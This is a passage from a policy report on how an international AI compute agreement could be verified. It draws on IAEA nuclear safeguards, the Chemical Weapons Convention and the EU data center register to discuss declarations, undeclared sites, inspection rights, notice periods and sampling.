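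The objection is right that money alone would not be enough. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, which the Agency said seriously affected its work at enrichment plants. A larger budget could not have sent those inspectors back. But the IAEA's record also shows that governments can consent to inspections and still keep the inspecting body short of staff and equipment. Declarations cost little, so governments could afford an agreement, but they might still underfund it.

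Voluntary contributions would be a weak solution. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but already depends on voluntary contributions for new capabilities. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes plans to explore a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies for innovation projects. AI companies could afford to be generous, but an inspecting body that relied on gifts from the companies it inspected would have trouble proving its independence. Compulsory fees, set by a published formula and collected by governments, would be safer. Findlay's report suggests a related idea, a fund through which countries planning new reactors would contribute in advance to the cost of their safeguards.

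A formula would also help with growth, which threatens an AI body's budget more than it has the IAEA's. The IAEA's list of locations hardly grows, so a budget that rises with inflation loses little per location. If an AI body's budget rose only with inflation while its list grew as fast as the number of large hyperscale data centers, by 13% to 20% a year, the money available for each site would fall by 31% to 42% in three years. Linking the budget to the number of declared sites, or to their total computing capacity, would prevent this without annual renegotiation.

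## Why facilities go missing from declarations

Even a well-funded inspecting body can only visit the sites it knows about. A site can be missing from a state declaration because the government hides it, because its operator evades the duty to report, or because of an ordinary failure, such as a company not knowing about the rule. Ordinary failures increase as the number of private declarants grows, but the nuclear record shows that governments can conceal sites even when there are few declarants.

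### Concealment by governments and evasion by companies

Iran's nuclear industry is small and state-run. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors used complementary access to visit three places that Iran had not declared, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. In the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi reported that all three had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Some of the work used undeclared nuclear material, and the IAEA cannot tell whether that material is still outside safeguards.

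State control probably made the concealment easier. The government that wrote the declaration also ran the program, so there was no independent company whose records might contradict it. North Korea's undeclared enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon are also state-run.

A government that wanted to hide AI chips in a private data center would need the operator, its suppliers and perhaps foreign investors to keep quiet. It could avoid this by building its own site, which a large private industry would then help conceal. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites above the declaration threshold. Its government hides one, and 5% of the others are missing by mistake. If all the missing sites are equally easy to find, an inspector who finds one has only a 2% chance of having found the hidden one. If mistakes affected 0.1% of sites, the chance would be about 50%. Because an undeclared data hall would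 usually have an innocent explanation, finding one would be less alarming than finding an undeclared enrichment plant, which nobody forgets to declare.

Companies have their own reasons to evade a declaration, such as protecting a customer's identity or getting around a limit on chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in breach of export controls. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. That sum would buy about 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each, enough for a site of about 7 MW. With more declarants, more companies could evade declaration, but how many try depends mainly on what the agreement restricts and how likely they are to be caught.

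The number of ordinary failures to report is easier to predict. If *N* sites must report and each reports with probability *p*, the expected number missing is *N* × (1 − *p*). With 1,360 sites and a 95% chance of reporting, 68 would be missing. At the same rate, 36 of the 721 nuclear facilities under safeguards in 2018 would have been missing, but licensing makes such omissions much rarer. Data centers have no such license, and the best evidence on how many would report comes from a register that already covers them.

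### Who reported to the European register

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers to report if their computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. Operators give the site's name, owner, location, floor area, power capacity, and energy and water use. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection from publishing this information, and it allows other operators to leave out trade secrets. The first reports to the EU's database were due in September 2024 and covered 2023. Since 2025 the deadline has been May 15, which is also the Additional Protocol's deadline for annual updates.

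Consultants led by the accounting firm EY analyzed the first round of reporting in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). By June 2025, nine months after the deadline, they had usable reports from 770 sites, or 35% of the 2,199 data centers they estimated the EU had.

| Member states | Estimated data centers | Data centers that reported | Share |
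|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| The other 20 | 718 | 127 | 18% |
| **Total** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** |

The 35% is only a rough guide to how many operators obeyed the rule. The estimate of 2,199 includes sites too small to have to report, and only about 600 of the 770 that reported were known to be above the 500 kW threshold. The response rate among sites above the threshold would be about 55% if they made up half of the 2,199, and about 36% if they made up three quarters. The estimate could also be too low, because it relies heavily on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators choose whether to appear. No member state could give the consultants a complete count of the data centers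 on its territory, so they could not check the estimate against official figures.

The response rate was higher in the countries with the most data centers. In the seven countries with more than 100 each, 43% of data centers reported, compared with 18% in the other 20 countries. Six countries supplied no usable data, including Cyprus, with an estimated 18 sites, and Estonia, which sent ranges instead of exact figures for three sites. The response rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the national authority, although at any given rate, more declarants produce more omissions.

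Many national authorities were not ready to collect the data. At the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, 21 member states had not passed the national rules required for reporting (Dietrich, 2025, *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*). Three had not named a representative to start the process, so even willing operators there could not report to the EU database. Ireland had trouble setting up a collection system, and Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, although both ended with above-average response rates. Fining companies would have done little to fix these problems.

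Divided control of facilities also caused gaps in reporting. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported, and many colocation operators have no access to data about their tenants' computers. Contracts may also forbid operators to share such data. Where several data centers share a facility, the EU regulation calls for a separate report from the operator of each. If the 500 kW threshold also applies to each data center separately, a large building divided among small operators could go unreported.

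### What the European reports contained

Some of the reports submitted in the first round were also unreliable. The consultants judged that 77% of the participating sites had given consistent figures. For 183 sites, the reported energy use did not fit the reported power capacity. Running at full power, these sites would typically have used the reported energy in fewer than 50 hours, or would have needed more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

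Mistakes with units probably explain some of the implausible figures in the EU data. The average site reported 17 MW of installed computing power, but its electricity use averaged only 2.3 MW over the year. The median site reported 1.3 MW. If one site of that size entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the EU average would rise by about 1.8 MW. The consultants are preparing automatic checks that would warn operators when they enter an implausible figure. An AI register could use the same method to catch an error like Crusoe's 28.8 million chips at Abilene before it reached the state declaration.

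Reporting improved somewhat in the second round, at least in the Netherlands. The country published reports for 104 data centers, 24 more than the year before, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Estimates of the country's total range from 184 to 289, so between 36% and 57% had reported. But 27% of the reporting sites, with 48% of the reported floor space, left out their total and computing energy use. These sites were on average about two and a half times as large as those that gave the figures, so small server rooms may not account for most of the gaps.

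Confidentiality was a growing problem. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the second round as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality", though it considers the Netherlands more open than any other member state. Even there, a Lighthouse Reports investigation found that only 44 of 186 large data centers had public figures for electricity use by late 2025, according to a summary in TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Uptime's figures imply about 76, so the two evidently counted differently. A site that withholds its electricity use from the public may still have reported it to the government. An AI agreement could keep declarations secret, as the IAEA does, but it would lose the help of journalists and researchers who might notice a missing site.

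The European Commission has since tried to make reporting easier and more useful. It says it has published a guide for operators and a list of national contacts. In September 2026 it proposed that the database automatically produce an efficiency label for each reporting site, with grades from A to G for measures such as energy efficiency, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). It also plans to propose minimum performance standards in 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Such standards could give operators of inefficient sites a reason not to report them.

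European operators have so far had little to gain by hiding data centers, so the gaps in the EU's register mainly reflect ordinary failures to report. A limit on AI chips would give companies a much stronger motive to evade. An AI register could still achieve a higher response rate than the EU's if it covered only the largest sites, whose operators have lawyers and compliance staff. But it could not simply reuse the EU's data. Operators report server capacity to the EU, but the consultants suspected that the measure was too vague to capture the performance of servers with graphics processors, the chips most AI data centers use. An AI register would also have to drop the EU's exemption for defense, since military data centers are among those that other governments would most want to know about.

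### How the IAEA looks for undeclared sites

The IAEA checks a state's declaration against other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's evidence into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Roughly once a year, analysts compare all the evidence on each state and look for contradictions. For example, they would want to know why a state that declares no enrichment work has engineers publishing papers about centrifuges.

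Much of the public information comes through a database called the Open Source Information System. Twice a day, software adds news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other items that contain nuclear keywords. It tags each item with the relevant countries and facilities and predicts how relevant the item is. An analyst responsible for a group of countries then confirms or discards the items, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

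The IAEA estimates how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon partly by using a model of an undeclared facility. It says experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define the model, which includes standard times for processing enough material for one weapon. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a plant. The IAEA uses its time estimates to set targets for detecting each undeclared step, and relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters to meet them.

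Where inspectors have no access, the Agency has to judge from outside. Grossi reported that it inferred that a laboratory at Yongbyon, in North Korea, was reprocessing spent fuel, partly because a steam plant was operating almost continuously. The Agency also noticed that a new building at Yongbyon had similar dimensions and features to the enrichment plant at Kangson.

Sampling can reveal activities long after they end. Inspectors found uranium particles at the three Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020, although the program there had ended in the early 2000s and Iran had, according to Grossi, tried to sanitize the sites. AI chips leave no comparable residue. After a company removes them, the empty racks, cables and cooling pipes might show that a hall once held powerful computers, but not which chips they contained or what they did.

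An AI agency would also have less time, since a company can install a large cluster within months, as xAI did in Memphis. A state that already had spare chips and an empty building might need only weeks. The agency could model an undeclared data center in the same way, with standard times for obtaining chips, power and cooling, but would need to repeat the assessment far more often.

### Finding an undeclared AI cluster

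*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Verifiers must account for all activity in known data centers and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips spread over many places. The paper focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes most small server rooms.

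Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, and two use devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The monitoring devices cannot find a hidden site, because someone has to know where the chips are to attach the devices. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence make up the other three layers and can apply to undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and open sources as useful but less robust supplements.

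The next table rates these and several other methods for a campus with 70,000 H100s and a leased hall with 700. The ratings are estimates based on the reasons below.

| Method | Large campus | Small leased hall |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip sales and imports | Good | Weak for one hall, better for many |
| Satellite images | Good | Very weak |
| Electricity use | Good | Weak |
| Public information | Good | Weak |
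| Whistleblowers and interviews | Fairly good | Weak |
| National intelligence | Fairly good | Weak |
| Visit to a suspect site | Good | Good if inspectors arrive quickly |

Records of chip sales are the closest equivalent to nuclear material accounts. An authority could estimate the number of chips missing from a country's declaration by a similar calculation:

- unaccounted chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared

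Suppose a country should have two million H100s and its records are accurate to within 1%. A shortfall of up to 20,000 chips could then be a bookkeeping error. A hidden campus with 70,000 chips would stand out, but a hall with 700 would not, and neither would 20 such halls together. The calculation doesn't show where the missing chips are. But the shortfall is the same whether they are in one building or a hundred, so this is the only method here that could reveal a large dispersed collection as easily as a campus. Smuggling weakens the method because chips that enter under false labels appear in neither the import records nor the declaration. The authority would need the exporting country's records to notice them.

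Satellite images can reveal a large campus but seldom a small hall in an existing building. Radar can see through cloud, and thermal images may show roughly how much energy a site uses. Krawec suggests a case study of how well these techniques can assess data centers. Even a good image can't show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Electricity use also makes a large site easier to detect than a small one, because a 100 MW campus is one of the largest users on its local grid, while a small hall's electricity is part of the building's bill.

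Krawec assessed 24 IAEA tools and considers an AI version of the Open Source Information System, a database of public information, highly feasible, since researchers could build one without the consent of any government or company. It could collect announcements, patents, research papers and shipping records for computing hardware. A large campus would normally appear in it long before opening, because local newspapers report on planning disputes and suppliers advertise their contracts. But a company that rents a hall and installs a few racks may attract no public attention, and a government hiding a military site could keep its suppliers quiet.

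Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible and suggests that AI developers could publish more about their models and audits. Companies that want to evade an agreement will not volunteer the evidence, but honest reports would reduce the number of sites analysts had to investigate. A more useful measure for finding missing sites comes from the IAEA's voluntary scheme, which lets states report extra trade data, including shipping routes, every month or quarter instead of once a year. If governments that export AI chips did the same, the agency would learn where chips had gone even if the importing state reported nothing.

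Krawec gives a low rating to a compulsory list of all the hardware at each site, modeled on the IAEA's physical inventory listings, because it requires an international agency with the power to demand it. Such a list could reveal chips missing from a declared data center, but it would not reveal an undeclared data center unless the agency could also compare the lists with sales.

People who work at a hidden site may also report it. If each of *n* people who know about the site would report it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten people and more than 99% for 500. A large campus would therefore be very hard to hide if people decided independently, but they may all be loyal to the same government or afraid of it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to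 use but uncertain in effect, for much the same reason.

Whistleblowers would do little to expose ordinary failures to declare a site, whatever its size. Technicians in a rented hall have no reason to suspect that their employer forgot to file a report. Interviews have the same weakness, because people can answer truthfully without knowing whether anyone declared the site. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages or recruit a source, but they would be unlikely to do so for 700 chips unless they had reason to think the chips were part of something larger. They might also keep a discovery secret to protect the source, which would leave the declaration incomplete.

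Whichever method raises the suspicion, inspectors eventually have to visit the site. The operator of a campus with 70,000 chips could not remove everything before they arrived. A hall with 700 chips might contain only about 90 servers, which a few workers with a truck could clear in a day. The IAEA's normal 24 hours' notice could therefore be too long for a small site, especially as the chips, unlike nuclear material, would leave no particles for inspectors to find.

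Methods such as satellite imagery and informants are least effective for small leased halls, where accidental omissions are also hardest to avoid. With tenant lists from colocation companies, the authority could find most tenants who failed to declare through carelessness, and reserve the more intrusive methods for suspected concealment.

### Missing computing power and missing sites

An omission matters more when it leaves out more computing power. The table shows three ways the country with two million H100s could have an incomplete declaration.

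| Missing from the declaration | Number of sites | H100s | Share of the country's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100 MW campus | 1 | 70,000 | 3.5% |
| Leased halls of 1 MW each | 100 | 70,000 | 3.5% |
| Server rooms of 100 kW each | 300 | 21,000 | 1.1% |

If this country had 1,000 sites, a declaration that left out only the campus would list 99.9% of them. One that left out the 300 server rooms would list only 70% but include more of the country's computing power. Similarly, the 101 smallest sites in the European register each had no more than 500 kW, so together they had at most about 50 MW, half as much as a single 100 MW campus. Ireland's 15% response rate could also be more serious than it looks, because data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity and many of them are large.

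A campus is also more useful than the same number of chips in unconnected rooms. Suppose each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that. A campus with 70,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold for models in the Commerce Department's proposal, in about 41 days. A room with 70 chips would need about 113 years. If a thousand unrelated companies each forgot to declare such a room, none of them could train a large model with the missing chips.

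Leaving small halls out of declarations becomes serious again if one developer controls many of them and connects them. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but developers have already trained models across several data centers. This is why Baker and colleagues include decentralized collections of chips in the search for undeclared computing. A search only for big buildings would miss them. An authority could tolerate some missing small halls if it checked chip sales and rental contracts for a single buyer or user behind many of them.

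## Whether inspectors could enter and check private data centers

An authority that knows about a data center still has to check what its operator reported. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, and they have to arrive before the operator can change what they would find. They also have to check the chips without learning the company's secrets, and visit enough sites to make false reports risky. Nuclear safeguards are a useful precedent for entry and notice, but they cover few private businesses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, selects sites to inspect from more than 5,000 industrial plants, so its experience is closer to what an AI inspectorate would face.

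### The right to enter

Licensing makes it simple for inspectors to enter nuclear facilities. A company that operates an American reactor must admit the NRC's inspectors, and the IAEA's if the Agency has selected its facility. Refusing would put its license at risk. Data centers have no such license, so their operators would not face that risk if they refused entry.

The US Constitution also protects private businesses from unreasonable searches. In 1978, in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner refused them. The Court makes an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, but data centers are unlikely to qualify soon. In a 2015 case about hotels, the Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running automobile junkyards.

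The warrant in such cases is an administrative one, which is fairly easy to get. The government can get it by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan, without having to show that the company has probably broken the law. Random selection from a list of declared sites should qualify as a neutral plan.

Two American laws already apply this approach to international inspectors. One of them, the 2006 law that implements the Additional Protocol, requires officials to ask the owner, operator or occupant for consent before complementary access. That person may refuse for any reason or none, and the government may then ask a judge for an administrative warrant without the company taking part in the hearing. If the protocol allows two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution permits.

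The 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rule for routine inspections but a stricter one for challenge inspections, which a member state can request if it suspects another of cheating. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of probable wrongdoing. Inspectors would therefore find it hardest to enter the sites that other countries most suspect. That evidence might come from a foreign intelligence agency that doesn't want to show it to an American judge. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and the American version of the Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion. A president could easily apply such a clause to a data center that trains models for the military.

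Other countries give companies less room to refuse. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 lets a minister authorize an OPCW inspection without a judge's approval and makes it an offense to obstruct one. The British energy department (DESNZ), which applies the act, says in its guidance to companies that the government consulted the chemical industry intensively before the convention took effect.

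When several companies rent space in one data center, more people can refuse an inspection. American courts generally don't let a landlord consent to a search of a tenant's premises, so the owner of a building with 30 tenants could admit inspectors to the corridors and the power room but not to the tenants' locked cages. If the tenants objected, the government might need 30 warrants, or one that named all 30 spaces.

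Governments could avoid most of these disputes by getting consent in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept regulation, which could in time include inspections. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. A company's agreement to admit inspectors would work much like a license condition, because a company that refused them would lose its next delivery of chips. This would be a strong incentive for a company that replaces its chips every few years. It would have little effect on chips that companies already own, and even less effect in a country that can make its own chips.

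### Notice, and what an operator can do with it

The right to enter is less useful if the operator has time to prepare. Under the model comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives a week's notice of most routine inspections and 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. It may also make some routine inspections without notice. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol needs 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours'. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice at plants that handle the riskier commercial chemicals and 120 hours' notice at most others.

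An operator might use this time in either of two ways. If it had more chips than it reported, it would remove the extra ones. If it had moved some of its declared chips to a secret site, it would bring them back. Both require people to handle heavy servers, so the number of chips they can move depends on the notice:

- chips moved = teams × hours × servers per team per hour × chips per server

If an operator had ten teams, and each could disconnect and load two eight-chip servers an hour, together they could move 160 chips an hour. The table compares this rate with three sizes of site.

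| Notice | Chips moved | Share of a 700-chip hall | Share of a 10,000-chip site | Share of a 70,000-chip campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 320 | 46% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 24 hours | 3,840 | 100% | 38% | 5% |
| 48 hours | 7,680 | 100% | 77% | 11% |
| 120 hours | 19,200 | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The pace is an assumption, and a company with more staff could move chips faster, up to the capacity of its loading docks. But the sites differ enough that a day's notice would still be acceptable for counting the chips on a large campus and far too long for a small hall. The chemical industry's five days' notice would be too long for both.

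Giving only two hours' notice is difficult when inspectors have to fly to the site. The IAEA can do it because its staff are already at the site for another reason. AI inspectors could do something similar in an area with many data centers by keeping a team there and choosing the building on the morning of the inspection. In the United States, the government would have to ask a judge for a warrant beforehand.

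A long delay can spoil an inspection even when the government cooperates. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), chemical weapons experts from Syria's former government reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the organization in August 2025. Syria and the OPCW postponed the visit because nobody could guarantee the team's safety, and the OPCW advised the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the inspectors arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation. The explanation may be true, but the inspectors can no longer count what was at the base. If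 AI chips were removed from a data center during a similar delay, they could be running in another building.

An operator can change what its chips are doing much faster than it can move them. It can save a training run, stop it and start harmless work within minutes, so even two hours' notice would be too long for an inspector to catch a forbidden run in progress. To check how the chips have been used, inspectors need evidence about the whole period since their last visit.

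*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check how a data center has used its chips. The data center keeps a record of the work its chips have done. Verifiers check parts of the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

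The share of computing time that an operator must account for depends on the size of the site. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million hours on one H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A site with 10,000 H100s has 88 million chip-hours a year, so its operator must account for only 21% of them to rule out such a run. A campus with 70,000 has 613 million, and its operator must account for 89%. Large campuses are the easiest sites to count but need the most complete records of use. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult, partly because both sides would trust few data centers and a state could spread a run over many sites.

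### Confirming the chips without exposing secrets

Companies will object that foreign inspectors could learn valuable secrets. The usual answer is managed access, in which the inspected party shields sensitive items while inspectors do the checks they need. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial information, but the arrangements must still let the IAEA get credible assurance that nothing is undeclared.

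The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways for a site to protect sensitive information during a challenge inspection. The site can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or admit only one member of the team to an especially sensitive area. All of these measures would work in a data center. Inspectors don't need access to the models, the training data or the screens on which engineers monitor a run to count chips.

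Scher and Thiergart believe governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips aren't removed. They also describe an alternative in which chips prove their location remotely. A chip would respond to messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. This would spare companies the visits and might reveal only a chip's general location. But it requires new chips or an additional processor beside existing ones. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key, the secret number that identifies it, could also fake the responses.

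A physical count would start with the operator's list of racks and serial numbers. Inspectors would count the racks, pick some at random, and have staff open them. They would compare the serial number on each label with the one stored in the chip, because smugglers have already put false labels on Nvidia chips. If 50 of 1,000 racks differ from the list, a random sample of 57 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten differ, inspectors have to sample about 260 for the same chance. The company would therefore have to expose fewer racks if the agreement allowed an error of a few percent.

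| Method | What it can confirm | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | The approximate number of chips | The hall's layout and spare capacity |
| Reading serial numbers | That a declared chip is present and isn't on another site's list | The model and when the company bought it |
| Seals on racks or cages | That nobody has opened them since the last visit | When staff do repairs |
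| Cameras at exits | That no large equipment has left or arrived | Who works at or visits the site |

Seals suit nuclear material in storage better than working chips. Staff replace failed chips so often that they would keep breaking any seals on individual servers, and inspectors would have to decide which breaks were innocent. Cameras at the exits would record every delivery and removal without interrupting repairs. Seals would still be useful on halls where a company stores switched-off chips.

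None of these four methods can show what the chips are computing. Belfield describes a method that would reveal a little more, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A competitor could still learn from the results how busy a company's data centers were, so the inspectorate would have to keep the results confidential.

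In shared buildings, inspectors may see the equipment of tenants who have nothing to declare. Colocation contracts often restrict who may enter a tenant's space, and some customers choose a building for its security. A law on inspections should override those terms, and owners should tell tenants so before they sign. Inspectors could stay out of the cages of tenants with no AI chips, but only if they can confirm that those cages contain none. They might do this by looking through the mesh from the corridor and asking to open a few cages at random.

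### Thousands of private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and covers ordinary companies that make solvents, pesticides, plastics and medicines. It sorts their plants by the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except as weapons, and plants may make them only in small amounts for purposes such as research. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The largest group of plants, "other chemical production facilities", makes unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that might be adapted to make weapons. The table shows 2024 figures from OPCW (2025) and averages calculated from them.

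| Type of plant | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between inspections | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Other production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8 |
| **Total** | **5,502** | **5,072** | **200** | **25** | **11** |

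About four times as many plants are open to OPCW inspection as there are locations on the IAEA's list. To manage this number, the OPCW visits few plants and concentrates on the riskiest. A Schedule 2 plant is typically inspected about every five and a half years, while an ordinary chemical plant might operate for three decades without an inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention often sets a higher threshold for inspecting a plant than for declaring it. According to India's National Authority for the convention, inspections begin at 200 metric tons a year for Schedule 3 and other production plants, and at 10 kg, one ton or ten tons for Schedule 2 plants, depending on the chemical. The Schedule 2 inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds, which is why only half of the declared Schedule 2 plants are open to inspection. An AI agreement could likewise ask for a short report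 on every site above 1 MW and allow inspections only at those above 10 MW.

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 plants for inspection by assessing their risk. For Schedule 3 and other production plants, it uses weighted random selection, which takes account of geographical balance and what the OPCW knows about each plant. A plant in both of these groups counts as already inspected after a visit under either, so it is selected less often.

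The convention also limits how many of these visits a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 and other production plants together, the maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower. This cap protects countries with large industries from constant inspections, but it would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. If the United States declared 750 large data centers, the formula would allow 40 visits, but the cap would reduce that to 20, or 2.7% of the sites. The United States and China together would receive at most 40 visits a year, although they hold most of the world's hyperscale capacity.

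The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector days. Grossi told the UN Security Council that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. If an OPCW day cost the same as the IAEA's average day in the field, the chemical inspections would cost about €30 million a year, or €5,400 per declared plant. The IAEA's average cost per location is about 26 times as high. The OPCW also saves on travel by inspecting several plants on one trip, and it made 54 such trips in 2024. Data center inspectors could easily do the same in places like Northern Virginia, where many data centers are close together.

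The number of OPCW industry inspections has fallen below what member states once considered necessary. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year during the pandemic, and by 2024 the number had recovered only to 200. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported returning to 241.

The declarations are often late or incomplete. In 2024, 76 of 102 states submitted their annual declarations on past activities by the deadline. Among the 88 states with something to declare, 68 were on time, according to a separate report by OPCW (2025). States were better at updating the lists of ordinary plants, where they kept 99.5% of the entries current. But inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of the 200 inspections, and three visits were wasted because incorrect declarations sent inspectors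 to plants that weren't open to inspection. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, but none left what the OPCW calls an "uncertainty".

Trade records were worse, with discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states that exceeded the declaration threshold. Most probably have innocent causes, such as one state recording a shipment in December and the other in January, or the two measuring a mixture differently. AI chips should be easier to match because each has a serial number. Still, the chemical figures show that importers' and exporters' records can disagree even when a treaty requires both.

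Companies seldom seem to turn routine inspectors away. In 2024 the OPCW completed all the industry inspections in its budget, and member states discussed technical matters such as whether to lengthen the notice period. But no state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, even though members have accused each other of serious violations. A state that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. Governments might likewise never make such requests under an AI agreement that relied on them to deal with suspicious data centers.

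The hardest disputes have concerned government programs. The OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's program. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and four research facilities. Meanwhile, the OPCW was inspecting thousands of private plants in other countries with little trouble.

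### What a random sample can find

Suppose *k* declared sites have false entries and inspectors visit a share *f* of all declared sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one false site is about:

- chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 300 visits among 1,360 sites, *f* is 22%. If five sites are false, the chance of visiting at least one is about 71%. With the same 300 visits among 10,000 sites, *f* is 3% and the chance falls to about 14%. To get back to 71%, the inspectorate would need about 2,200 visits. Lowering the declaration threshold therefore weakens random inspection unless the number of visits rises with the number of sites. The OPCW visits about 3% of ordinary chemical plants a year, so it would also have about a 14% chance of visiting at least one of five falsely declared plants.

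Repeated visits help if the false entries remain uncorrected. Over five years of new random samples, the chance of detection among 10,000 sites rises to about 53%. This would deter a company that planned to hide chips for a decade, but would do little to stop one that needs them for a single training run.

Inspectors may also visit a site and miss a false entry, perhaps because the operator has had a day to move chips. If they notice only half of the false entries they check, the formula uses half of *f*, and the chance of detection for 1,360 sites falls from 71% to 44%. A shorter notice period can therefore improve detection as much as a large increase in visits.

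Inspectors can do better by choosing sites according to risk. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sites have many chips, unclear ownership or a history of errors. The inspectorate could make 200 of its 300 visits to these and spread the other 100 among the remaining 9,500.

| Where the five false sites are | Purely random visits | Risk-weighted visits |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 500 high-risk sites | 14% | 92% |
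| Three high-risk, two others | 14% | 79% |
| All among the other 9,500 | 14% | 5% |

Weighting inspections toward riskier sites works much better than choosing sites at random if the inspectorate judges the risks correctly, but worse if it misjudges them. A company that knew the criteria could put its extra chips in the buildings that look least suspicious. The inspectorate should therefore keep the exact criteria secret and choose some sites at random.

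However inspectors choose, visits to declared sites find nothing at undeclared ones, which call for separate evidence such as chip sales.

### Iran, where the state controlled the sites

Private industry did not complicate inspections in Iran, where the government controls a small number of nuclear facilities and the safeguards agreement plainly requires it to admit inspectors. Iran had declared 22 facilities and one location outside facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In early June 2026, inspectors could enter only one of these, the Bushehr power plant.

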